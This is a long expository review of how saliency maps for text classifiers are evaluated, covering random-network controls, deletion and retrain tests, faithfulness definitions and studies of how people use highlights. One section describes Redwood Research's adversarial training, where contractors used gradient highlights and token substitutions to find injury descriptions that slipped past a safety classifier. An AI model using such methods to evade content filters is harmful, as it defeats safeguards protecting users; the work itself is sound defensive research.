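A similar problem has since turned up with sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into many separate features that people hope to interpret. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that a standard automatic score of how interpretable these features are was similar for trained models and models with random weights.

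*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It proposes treating random networks as a statistical control. One applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomized ones, and counts how many of the randomized networks do at least as well on some measure of the explanation's quality. The p-value is

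p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

In one of its experiments, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT much better than chance. But no layer gave significantly better results than the same layer in 100 randomized copies.

For a saliency map, the measure could be the correlation between the scores and the effects of actual changes to the text. This measure doesn't require the assumption that scores for a random network should be worthless, which is the weak point in the argument about infidelity. The paper also stresses that different ways of randomizing test different things. A random head tests whether a result depends on the head, shuffled labels test whether it depends on the labels, and a fully random network tests whether it depends on training at all.

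By this standard, Zafar and colleagues have little evidence about any single classifier. They drew one random head for each, and with B = 1 the p-value can't fall below 0.5. With 19 heads it could be as low as 0.05, and drawing them requires no retraining. Their conclusion depends instead on the pattern across 16 classifiers, which is consistent for SHAP and for the norm.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls randomization checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for the task at hand.

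## Tests that delete the highlighted words, and why they disagree

Most comparisons of saliency methods remove the words that a map scores highest and measure how much worse the classifier does, a test that needs no planted tokens or randomized networks. If the map is right about which words matter, removing its top words should hurt the classifier's performance more than removing the same number of random words. Zafar and colleagues' infidelity score came from such a test, and SHAP beat the gradient norm in all 16 of their cases. But *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) had already compared the norm with a Shapley method closely related to SHAP, and the norm won all nine comparisons.

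### The deletion curve

Atanasova and colleagues computed a map for every text in a test set. They replaced the highest-scoring 10% of tokens in each text with a mask token and measured the classifier's performance, then did the same with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%. If a map ranks the tokens well, the curve of performance against the share of masked tokens falls early, which leaves a small area under it.

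Suppose performance is 90% on the full texts, 40% with half the tokens masked and 33% with all of them masked. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of about 51, on a scale where perfect performance throughout would score 100. A worse map that left performance at 80% with half the tokens masked would score about 71.

The ERASER benchmark of 2020 made two related measures standard for single texts. If r stands for the highlighted words and p for the probability of the originally predicted class, then

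comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without r)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(r alone)

Good highlights have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency close to zero or below. The toy classifier that sums embeddings gives "the plot is dull" a probability of 0.948 of being negative. Without "dull" the probability is 0.475, and for "dull" alone it is 0.953. Highlighting just that word therefore gives a comprehensiveness of 0.47 and a sufficiency of −0.005, so it does well on both measures. The two can also come apart. In a review that calls a film "superb" and "excellent", highlighting only "superb" may be sufficient but not comprehensive, because "excellent" still supports the label. (Input reduction looks for small sufficient fragments.)

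### Three datasets and three architectures

Atanasova and colleagues used SNLI sentence pairs (about 27 tokens each), film reviews (835 tokens) and tweets labelled by sentiment (21 tokens). On each dataset they trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words. They trained five copies of each model from different starting values and averaged the results.

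The table gives the area under the deletion curve for SNLI, film reviews and tweets, in that order. Lower is better.

| Method | BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 38, 49, 39 | 34, 49, 36 | 38, 36, 37 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 37, 50, 37 | 32, 49, 36 | 38, 36, 37 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 57, 64, 56 | 47, 62, 64 | 50, 44, 49 |
| LIME | 48, 59, 42 | 56, 59, 66 | 52, 44, 55 |
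| Shapley sampling | 56, 66, 53 | 52, 60, 65 | 51, 44, 54 |
| Occlusion | 55, 69, 52 | 54, 60, 61 | 55, 45, 49 |

(Random scores gave 56, 49 and 56. Shapley sampling estimates the same game-theoretic averages as SHAP, and occlusion scores each token by the effect of replacing it with zeros.)

On the short texts, the norm was much better than random. On the film reviews it tied with random for BERT and the CNN, so the test gives no evidence that it ranked the words of a long review usefully. The LSTM's better figure of 36 is hard to interpret because Atanasova and colleagues report only one random figure per dataset for all three architectures. Their LSTM classified the reviews poorly even with nothing masked, scoring 57% to BERT's 86%, so its curve would be low under any ranking.

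Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the embedding, and two ways of combining the products gave very different results. Taking their mean ranks tokens exactly as the signed dot product does, and on BERT it was no better than random. Taking the length of the vector of products, which discards their signs, did about as well as the gradient norm. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out the differences between tokens. Wrong signs are another possible cause, since signed gradient times input also failed on BERT in the planted-token experiment.

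They also tried the mean of the plain gradient and got almost the same results as with the norm. This is surprising because the mean did far worse than the norm at finding planted tokens. Perhaps their software took absolute values before averaging, which would make the mean equivalent to the L1 norm.

### The verdict for gradients

Faithfulness under deletion was one of five properties that Atanasova and colleagues measured. The others were:

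- **Agreement with people.** The highest-scoring tokens should be those that human annotators marked.
- **Confidence indication.** One should be able to predict the classifier's confidence from the scores.
- **Rationale consistency.** If two copies of a model have similar internal activity on a text, their maps of it should be similar.
- **Dataset consistency.** If one model has similar internal activity on two texts, its maps of them should be similar.

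They scaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and averaged all five. On BERT, the gradient norm averaged 0.78 for SNLI, 0.69 for film reviews and 0.70 for tweets. In the same order, LIME averaged 0.81, 0.60 and 0.55, and random scores averaged 0.20, 0.52 and 0.19. A gradient method came first or second in all nine combinations of dataset and architecture, so they concluded that gradient methods did best overall. Gradient methods also needed little computation. On SNLI with BERT, Shapley sampling took about 330 times as much computation as the gradient norm.

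The conclusion fairly summarizes the five measures, but it gives agreement with people as much weight as the deletion test, and agreement with people measures plausibility, not faithfulness. LIME, Shapley sampling and occlusion were better at indicating confidence, so someone who cared only about that property would choose one of them instead.

The deletion results are harder to reconcile with those of Zafar and colleagues. They tested different classifiers, replaced words with the "unknown" token instead of a mask, and counted replacements until the label changed instead of tracking performance over a whole test set. The results of Shapley sampling also depend on the number of samples, especially for a review of 835 tokens. Neither paper shows which of these factors explains the disagreement.

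Occlusion's results are a reason to suspect the test. Occlusion scores each word by the effect of removing it, yet on BERT it did only slightly better than random on the short texts and much worse on the reviews. On Li and colleagues' bidirectional LSTM, deleting words by removal effect had worked better than deleting them by gradient times input. Occlusion replaces one word at a time with zeros, while the deletion curve replaces many words at once with masks, so a map that is right about the first kind of change can be wrong about the second.

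### Masked texts are unlike real ones

Nothing in an ordinary classifier's training makes it respond sensibly to a review with half the words masked. If performance falls, the masks may have removed important words, or the input may just have become strange. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) illustrates this with a sentiment classifier that gave "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99% probability of being positive. The top three words, according to integrated gradients rather than the gradient norm, were "beautiful", "images" and "solemn".

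Replacing these three words with the "unknown" token lowered the probability in steps to 72%. Replacing "The" and "and" as well raised it to 95%. When the words were deleted instead, the probability never fell below 88%, and the word "words" alone scored 95% positive. Neither procedure changed the label. A test that counts removals until the label changes would therefore give this map the worst possible score, even though its top three words had the largest combined effect.

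The same problem makes it risky to compare models. Crothers and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that were almost equally good at recognising toxic comments. With BERT, 9% of comments kept their label however many tokens they masked, compared with 86% with RoBERTa. About nine in ten comments in this dataset are harmless, and removing words from a polite comment rarely makes it toxic, so RoBERTa's unchanged labels may be correct. Crothers and colleagues also found that the classifiers' internal vectors for masked texts moved away from those for ordinary texts. They accept deletion tests for comparing maps of one model, but not for ranking models by how interpretable they are.

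### One map, two ways of removing a word

Even for a single model, the choice of replacement can decide which map wins. Suppose each embedding is one number, 3 for "superb" and 1 for "fun". A classifier multiplies the last word of a text by 0.7 and every other word by 0.1. For "superb fun" the output is

f = 0.1 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1

The gradient norm is 0.1 for "superb" and 0.7 for "fun", so the gradient-norm map ranks "fun" first. A rival map ranks "superb" first. The test removes each map's top word separately and compares the classifier's outputs. The map whose top word gives the lower output when removed is rated better.

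| Word removed | Output if a zero replaces it | Output if the word is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| fun (top of the norm map) | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| superb (top of the rival map) | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The norm map performs better when the mask is zero. It performs worse with deletion because "superb" moves into the last position, where its weight is seven times as large, and the output more than doubles. Both results are correct. Masking keeps the remaining words in their positions, while deletion gives the classifier a new, shorter text.

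Redundant words are a problem for either method. If the test removes "superb" early and "excellent" late, performance hardly falls between the two removals, even though the map may have been right to rank "excellent" low in the original text. Recomputing the scores after each removal, as in input reduction, would help.

### Retraining after the deletion

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to fix the problem of strange inputs with a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They replaced the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with an average colour, then trained a new network on the altered images. If the new network does badly, the reason can't be that it was never trained on images with blanked-out pixels.

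Their control experiment shows how large this effect can be. A standard image network classified 76.68% of photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels. A network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the first network had not been trained on such images, rather than because information was lost.

When the model was retrained after the deletions, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients were no better than random at finding informative pixels. Averaging the squared gradients of several noisy copies of an image worked much better. These gradients were taken with respect to pixels, so the results don't carry over directly to gradient norms for word embeddings.

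Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text. They point out that retraining makes the problem of redundancy worse. Masking "great" in "The movie is great. I really liked it" leaves the second sentence, from which a retrained classifier can still learn the sentiment. A correct map would then look unfaithful. Their version, Recursive ROAR, works in rounds:

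1. Train a classifier and compute a map for every text.
2. Mask the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and compute new maps with it.
4. Mask another tenth, keep the earlier masks, and repeat.

In the example, "liked" should get a high score once "great" is removed. Madsen and colleagues compare the resulting performance curve with one for random masking. Their summary score is the area between the two curves divided by the largest possible area, which would occur if performance fell immediately to its level with everything masked.

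They did test an L2 gradient norm, but they took the gradient with respect to a vector with a 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere, instead of the word's embedding. The derivative for each vocabulary entry is the dot product of that entry's embedding with the ordinary embedding gradient. The norm of these derivatives gives more weight to directions in which the vocabulary's embeddings are large, so it can rank tokens differently from the norm of the embedding gradient.

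No method was consistently best across eight datasets with an LSTM and RoBERTa, and the ranking depended on both the model and the task. On long medical records of patients with diabetes, gradients beat random masking only when the scores were recomputed after each round of masking. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much compute as the gradient norm, which was rarely worthwhile.

### What retraining measures instead

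ROAR's weakness is that it tests a retrained network rather than the one the map describes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too.

Hooker and colleagues use artificial data to show why deletion tests can fail without retraining. Each example had 16 numbers, only four of which carried information about the label. When the 12 uninformative numbers were ranked first and deleted in that order, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining. With retraining, it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues take this as proof that retraining is needed to expose a bad ranking.

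However, all 16 numbers shared a source of noise. A linear model fitted to such data gives weight to the uninformative numbers because it can use them to subtract the noise from the others, so the original model did depend on them. The test without retraining correctly measured what the model depended on, while ROAR correctly measured where the data contain information about the label.

Text classifiers can have the same mismatch. If a classifier relies on a film's title and ignores an equally predictive rating, a faithful map highlights the title. When the title is removed, a new classifier can learn to use the rating and do just as well. Recursive ROAR would eventually mask the rating too, but by then the maps come from retrained classifiers instead of the user's classifier. The masks can also leak the label. If they cover different parts of positive and negative reviews, a retrained classifier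 could learn the label from the pattern of gaps. For images, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR related to how blurry a map is.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids retraining for every test. It trains the classifier once on a mixture that includes masked texts, so that masks become ordinary inputs, and then runs the recursive procedure on that same classifier. It also checks whether each masked text still resembles the training data. This tests the model one wants to explain, but only if that model was trained with masks from the start.

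### Language models and random highlights

The choice of replacement also has a large effect in practice. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on film-review sentences, full film reviews, SNLI and news topics. For each text, they kept the highest-scoring fifth of the tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens sampled from other texts. They tried to exclude replacements that pointed to a label, to avoid adding new evidence.

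They measured how much of the original prediction survived:

retention = (s_kept − s_empty) / (s_full − s_empty)

where each s is the model's score for its original answer, given the kept words, an empty text or the full text. In their illustration, the highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive" come from "a gorgeous witty seductive movie". The full text scores 0.78 and an empty one 0.50. Deleting the other words gives 0.72, so retention is 0.79. Replacing them gives 0.61 and a retention of 0.39.

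Such a number means little by itself, since random words might preserve the prediction equally well. They therefore compared each set of highlights with 50 random sets of the same size and reported the win rate, the share of random sets that the highlights beat. A useless map should have a win rate of about 50%.

The largest difference between the two kinds of removal was for attention maps. On SNLI, the attention maps of Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement, while its gradient maps scored 84% and 83%. In five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, changing the kind of removal moved the attention maps' win rate across 55%, the threshold for positive evidence.

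Half of the gradient maps, 14 out of 28, had a win rate below 50% with deletion, compared with four of the attention maps. Basu and Chakraborty call such maps "anti-faithful", which is too strong for six of the 14, because their win rates were between 45% and 50% and may be no better than chance. The failures were clear in four sentences that they examined closely, where gradient maps of Llama 3.1 selected words such as "a" instead of the adjectives and lost to every random set under both kinds of removal.

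On SNLI, the win rate of gradient maps ranged from 30% for GPT-2 to 97% for Llama 3.1. GPT-2's rate also varied with the wording of the prompt; one wording gave 15% and another 69%. GPT-2 answered about a third of these questions correctly, which is about chance, so there may have been little sensible behaviour for any map to explain.

A smaller test on GPT-2 by Basu and Chakraborty confirms that the order of two methods can flip. Attention beat gradients by 60% to 53% when they deleted words, but gradients beat attention by 22% to 13% when they replaced words with an "unknown" token. They attribute the much lower figures under replacement to the model's degenerate responses to masks. They recommend reporting results for at least two kinds of removal and treating any gap between the results as uncertainty about the map.

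They describe their score only as "gradient", so these results and those of their BERT test may or may not apply to the norm. On full film reviews, gradients scored 0.52 for sufficiency and LIME 0.18, whereas on short sentences LIME led by 0.62 to 0.39. Atanasova and colleagues had found the reverse for the norm, which did well on short texts but no better than random on reviews. Their test removed the highlighted words, whereas the sufficiency test kept them, which may be enough to explain the difference.

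### How much text survives the test

Some newer tests use the scores, not only their order. They keep each word's embedding with a probability equal to its score and otherwise set it to zero, then measure how much the model's output changes. A word with a score of 0.8 is kept in 80% of trials on average. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this method favors maps with high scores everywhere.

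On film reviews with a Llama model, a random map kept 80 words on average and a gradient map kept 21. The random map got the better sufficiency score, 0.132 against 0.087, because it left more of the review in place.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that all maps keep the same expected share of the words. With α = 0.5, for example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 become 0.9 and 0.5, which preserves their order but raises the expected share from 53% to 70%. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve, where a larger area is better.

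Averaged over five datasets, the corrected scores were as follows.

| Model and measure | Plain gradient | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, sufficiency | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.427 |
| One model, comprehensiveness | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.779 |
| Other model, sufficiency | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.365 |
| Other model, comprehensiveness | 0.490 | 0.493 | 0.499 |

(The models are Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion.)

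Plain gradients now beat random scores on sufficiency for both models, but on comprehensiveness for only one. On short film-review sentences, they did worse than random on comprehensiveness for both models. Most methods beat random only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the maps put the top words in the wrong order.

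They computed "vanilla gradients" with a software package's default settings and don't specify how those settings reduce each gradient to one score, so the result is evidence about plain gradients but may not be evidence about the L2 norm. Even with their correction, a text with some embeddings set to zero is still unlike anything in the training data.

### Faithful to which change?

If the verdict depends on the change that one makes to the text, a claim of faithfulness should name the change. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen and colleagues build this into their definition. They call an attribution faithful with respect to a model, a stated family of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions. One is agreement, which means that the scores predict the effect of every intervention in the family:

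|Δf − Δf̂| ≤ ξ

Here Δf is the change in the logit after the intervention, and Δf̂ is the change predicted from the scores. The other condition is validity, which means that the model's training must have prepared it for the altered inputs, for instance by including masked texts.

Madsen and colleagues argue that gradient methods fail the first condition because they measure only local sensitivity. They argue that perturbation methods such as SHAP and occlusion fail the second because they usually rely on inputs that the model never learned to handle. By this standard, the deletion curves of Atanasova and colleagues also lack validity, unless pretraining with masks prepared BERT well enough for such inputs.

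The charge against gradients is an argument, not an experimental result, and it is too broad. In a linear model, the full gradient satisfies agreement even with ξ = 0. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be a useful proxy if the model is nearly linear over the relevant range, but they object that standard training doesn't ensure this and that users often can't check it. The toy recurrent network supports their objection, because its gradient missed almost the whole effect of setting "hate" to zero.

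Unlike the full gradient, the gradient norm gives no prediction Δf̂ for a particular replacement. To meet the agreement condition, a user would have to add a rule for turning norms into predicted effects. No such rule could work for "the plot is dull", because its four words have equal norms but very unequal removal effects.

Deletion tests need more detailed specifications for language models that write their answers, because each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes stating which output score is being explained, which words can receive credit and what stays fixed. A deletion test should then alter only the eligible words and measure the same output score. Nguyen's experiments covered only integrated gradients. Its word rankings beat random rankings for 91% of outputs when the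 test removed the top words first, and for 78% when the test started with all the eligible words removed and restored the top ones first. Nguyen also found that word scores that failed completeness could still rank words well, so checking completeness can't replace a deletion test.

### Interventions inside the model

One can also intervene on a model's internal activity instead of its words. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using a small version of GPT-2 and film-review sentences. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activity in one layer into 32,768 features and examined 116 of them. They scored features rather than words. Their gradient score was the derivative with respect to a feature, multiplied by the feature's distance from its average, and they did not test the gradient norm.

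They trained a small neural network to predict sentiment from the features and computed the scores on that network. Then they strengthened each feature inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The rank correlation between the size of a feature's score and the size of its effect was only 0.20 for gradient times input, and 0.28 for both integrated gradients and SHAP. Only the correlations for integrated gradients and SHAP were statistically significant. For the direction of the effect, all three correlations were slightly negative and not significant.

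The three methods' scores correlated much better with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right, even when several maps of a text all highlight the same words. However, part of the gap with the measured effects may arise because the scores explained the small network while the interventions measured GPT-2 itself, and the two may use the features differently.

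Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences by adding a clause with a clear sentiment or deleting the only sentiment word. They then tested whether the scores identified the features whose activity had changed, this time with a linear predictor, for which the three methods give identical average scores. The result was 0.79 for additions and 0.51 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-2's preference between the two words had shifted in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so the missing word usually did affect the model, but the scores didn't show which features had changed.

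## Highlights used to help people find a classifier's errors

People can also use a saliency map to look for texts that a classifier gets wrong. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used the gradient norm for this purpose. Redwood wanted a classifier that almost never makes one particular kind of mistake, so it paid contractors to find the classifier's remaining mistakes and then trained the classifier on them.

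The classifier filtered the output of a language model that added a fourth sentence to three sentences of fan fiction. It rejected continuations that introduced a physical injury to a character. Ziegler and colleagues chose this simple task to practise preventing rare but catastrophic failures, and they counted a missed injury as a catastrophe. Their classifier was a version of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, with 304 million parameters. They set its threshold so strictly that it rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. At that threshold, it missed only 2 of the 2,447 injurious continuations in a test set of about 100,000, so finding more errors by random sampling would have been very slow.

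The contractors instead wrote or edited texts until the classifier accepted one that still described an injury. In the first round they had only a display of the classifier's score. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the texts they had found. For the third round, Ziegler and colleagues added two features to the contractors' editing tool:

- **Highlights.** The tool coloured the tokens with the highest gradient norms yellow.
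- **Substitutions.** When a contractor clicked on a token, the tool listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each one lowered the classifier's score. It could also suggest tokens to insert.

### Two features and one comparison

In a smaller experiment, contractors attacked the first classifier and the one retrained on all three rounds, with and without the new features. The table gives the average time to find one error, with 95% confidence intervals.

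| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
| Retrained | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

The tool reduced the average time per error by 35% for the first classifier and by 41% for the retrained one. Contractors also found the work much more frustrating without it. Retraining roughly doubled the time per error whether or not they had the tool.

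This is good evidence for the tool as a whole, but it doesn't show that the highlights helped, because the contractors always had either both features or neither. The list of substitutions could account for the whole improvement from 20 minutes to 13. It might have reduced the time to 11 minutes by itself, with the highlights adding two minutes by drawing attention to the wrong tokens. The highlights could also have saved most of the seven minutes. Distinguishing these possibilities would require two more groups of contractors, one with only the highlights and one with only the substitutions.

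Ziegler and colleagues present the comparison as a measure of how much the substitution tool helped, and they call for research on how the different tools compare in effectiveness. They also did little to compare saliency scores. In a forum discussion of the project, one of them said that they had tried one or two other scores and that much more experimentation was needed.

That remark was a reply to a reader who recommended a different score, which multiplies each number in a token's embedding by the matching derivative, squares the products and adds them up. In the toy classifier that gives every word of "the plot is dull" a gradient norm of 2.24, this score is 5 for "dull" and at most 0.25 for the other words. But a word with the embedding (1, 2) would score 8 even though it contributes nothing to the logit. The square root of this score had done about as well as the gradient norm in Atanasova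 and colleagues' deletion tests.

### Choosing an edit and explaining a decision

A contractor deciding where to edit a text needs to know how sensitive the classifier is to each word, whereas someone asking why the classifier gave its answer needs to know how much each word contributed. In the toy classifier, the two can differ greatly. Replacing "is" with "superb" in "the plot is dull" raises the logit from −2.9 to 0.2 and changes the label, although "is" had contributed only −0.1. The evenly coloured map is therefore right for choosing an edit, but it doesn't show which word made the review negative.

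Redwood's interface told contractors that the highlighted tokens were likely to have more impact on the classification "if they're changed". This can be false for a particular token, since the steepest direction may not lead to any real word, but the contractor soon finds out by clicking on the token, which brings up a list of replacements. If none of them lowers the score much, the contractor tries another token.

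A poor map therefore does little harm. Suppose a text has 100 tokens and five of them have a useful replacement. Someone who clicks on tokens in random order will need about 17 clicks, on average, to reach one of the five. With a map that ranks one of them in its top three, they will need at most three clicks, and with a meaningless map they will need about 17 on average, the same as with random order.

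A person who reads the map as an explanation doesn't get this feedback. If the map highlights "eastwood" in a film review, nothing on the screen shows whether the name affected the label. The reader could change the name and run the classifier again, but the result would be better evidence than the map.

Contractors can catch a bad suggestion by trying the edit, but if they trust the highlights, they may never click on an uncoloured token that has an effective replacement. The errors they collect, and the examples used for retraining, could then cluster around tokens with steep gradients. The errors found in the project also depended on how people searched. The contractors tended to find borderline injuries, especially against the retrained classifiers, while the researchers found more blatant ones with the same tool by using different strategies.

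### Highlights without suggested substitutions

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave people highlights but no list of substitutions. They asked 173 online workers to edit hotel reviews so that a classifier trained to recognise fake reviews would change its answer. The edits had to preserve the experience the review described. Each worker first guessed the classifier's label, then had three minutes to edit and saw the classifier's confidence change in real time.

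The workers practised on 20 reviews, with or without highlights depending on their group. They also edited ten test reviews, spread among the practice ones, and nobody had highlights for these. The table shows the results for a BERT classifier.

| Help during practice | Labels changed in practice | Labels changed in test | Labels guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% | 57.1% |
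| LIME highlights | 14.4% | 7.7% | 56.4% |
| Integrated gradients highlights | 23.6% | 13.6% | 56.6% |
| Highlights from a linear model | 32.2% | 21.3% | 60.5% |
| The same, plus a list of 40 words | 40.6% | 31.6% | 55.7% |

(The linear model learned to imitate BERT's labels from the words in each review. The list contained its 20 strongest words for each class.)

Integrated gradients helped people edit reviews to change BERT's labels, but only while the highlights were visible. Neither integrated gradients nor any other method helped people predict the labels. People could use these highlights to find effective edits without learning anything measurable about how BERT classified reviews in general. In the test, only the group with the word list clearly changed more labels than the group without help. The list described BERT's behaviour across many reviews, whereas a saliency map covers one.

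Arora and colleagues' comparison with LIME shows that highlights can attract attention without being useful. The first word that workers replaced was among the top fifth of LIME's highlighted words 67% of the time, compared with 51% for integrated gradients, yet LIME didn't help them change more labels. The study did not test the gradient norm, and each group had only about 25 people.

*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) reports a similar result for people correcting automatic speech transcripts. With one highlighting setting, the odds that people changed an error were 2.64 times as high if it was highlighted. But they removed 48% of the word errors with this highlighting and 47% without any, which is not a significant difference. They appear to have corrected more of the highlighted errors and fewer of the others.

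Software can also choose which word to edit. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tested four classifiers on film reviews, news articles and software issue reports. A language model deleted or weakened one word in each text, and automatic checks discarded versions that changed the meaning or read unnaturally. When the software chose the word by occlusion, 4.63% of the new versions passed the checks and changed the classifier's label, compared with 3.91% when it chose at random. This advantage was small but statistically reliable. When the model inserted words instead of weakening them, occlusion had no reliable advantage over random choice (2.76% against 2.67%).

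How the software changed the word mattered more than how it chose the word. Rewriting by the language model succeeded in 4.27% of cases, averaged over both ways of choosing the word, and deleting the word succeeded in 1.48%. Chen and Besenk report that their explanation-guided method found 2.30 times as many errors as simpler edits. By their figures, the same rewriting methods would have found about 2.0 times as many with randomly chosen words, so most of the gain came from the rewriting.

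If this carried over to Redwood's tool, the substitutions would account for most of the time saved. But Chen and Besenk used occlusion rather than the gradient norm, and they made only one change to each text. Redwood's contractors could make many changes in a row, so highlights that saved a few clicks per change might have mattered more.

### How people read coloured words

Even a correct map can mislead people if they misread it. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) studied this by showing 50 online workers the same 150 sentences from reviews, with each word in a random shade of red. They told the workers that redder words had more influence on a sentiment classifier. The workers then rated, from 1 to 7, how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model.

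The colours were the only information the workers had about the model, so only the colours should have affected the ratings. Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model to find out what actually affected them. They repeated the study in German with a supposed fact-checking system, and then in English with real scores from integrated gradients.

| Study | People | Ratings | What affected ratings besides the shade of a word |
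|---|---|---|---|
| English, random colours | 50 | 7,500 | Length of word, length of sentence, order of sentences, sentiment of word, rank of its colour in the sentence |
| German, random colours | 25 | 3,750 | Length of word, length of sentence, order of sentences, position of word, capital letters, grammatical role |
| English, integrated gradients | 60 | 9,000 | Length of word, frequency of word, rank of its colour in the sentence |

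(The ratings in the last study were divided among three ways of displaying the scores. The effects listed are for the ordinary coloured text.)

The shade had by far the largest effect in the first study, so people used the colours roughly as intended. But word length also mattered in all three studies. In the first, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that ratings rose because a longer word has a larger coloured area. When two words have similar scores, their lengths could therefore determine which one seems more important.

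The workers also gave higher ratings to words with a strong positive or negative sentiment, which suggests that their ratings partly reflected what they themselves would find important. One worker rated a full stop only 3, despite its red colour, because they could not see why it would matter. Gradient-norm maps sometimes highlight punctuation, as in the headline about Nokia. If a classifier does depend on a full stop, readers may dismiss the highlight and miss the problem.

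*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) repeated the experiment with texts from Wikipedia, using both random scores and SHAP. It again found effects of word length, capital letters, grammatical role and the order in which people saw the sentences.

In their third study, Schuff and colleagues tested two remedies. The first used the statistical model from the English study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and made the colours of those words lighter or darker to compensate. This removed the effect of sentence order, but replaced the distortion from word length with a different one that was just as strong. The second showed the scores as bars instead of colours, so that long words no longer had a larger coloured area. This removed the effect of word length but not that of sentence order. Neither remedy removed most of the other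 distortions.

These distortions probably matter less for finding errors than for explaining decisions. A contractor who overlooks a short highlighted word loses some time, but someone who reads the map as an explanation may accept the wrong reason for the classifier's decision and see no sign that it is wrong.

### Decisions made with highlights

Many studies measure whether highlights help people judge the text itself. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed two such experiments. In one, people tried to recognise fake hotel reviews. Highlights from LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13). Random highlights raised it by 7 (3 to 10), so much of the gain may not have depended on which words were highlighted.

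In the other experiment, people judged the sentiment of book and beer reviews, and the effect of explanations ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. This difference makes sense because people are poor at recognising fake reviews without help but good at judging sentiment. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

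An explanation calculated only from a text and the classifier's prediction provably adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both and knows exactly how texts, predictions and correct answers are related. Real people don't know this, so an explanation can still help by drawing their attention to evidence they would have missed. A saliency map can also help someone searching for a classifier's errors because the gradient depends on the classifier's weights, which the person doesn't know. It can therefore reveal something about the classifier that isn't apparent from the text and the prediction.

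Knowing that a word affects a classifier's output is not enough to recognise an error. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) trained simple classifiers on reviews of hotels in Chicago. The city's name predicted that a review was fake, perhaps because people who invent reviews tend to write out the hotel's full name. A user who saw "Chicago" highlighted might think the classifier had made a mistake, even though the word is predictive in these reviews. The highlight could also be a warning, since the cue would probably not work for hotels elsewhere. Qu and colleagues asked language models to suggest broader patterns behind such words. A classifier that used these patterns did better on reviews from three other cities than one that used only individual words.

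Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to rate explanations from a system that detects fake reviews. People found written explanations easier to understand and more persuasive than word highlights from layer-wise relevance propagation. A language model had produced the written explanations to match how people say they judge reviews, so the ratings measure plausibility and don't show which kind of explanation would help people catch the classifier's errors.

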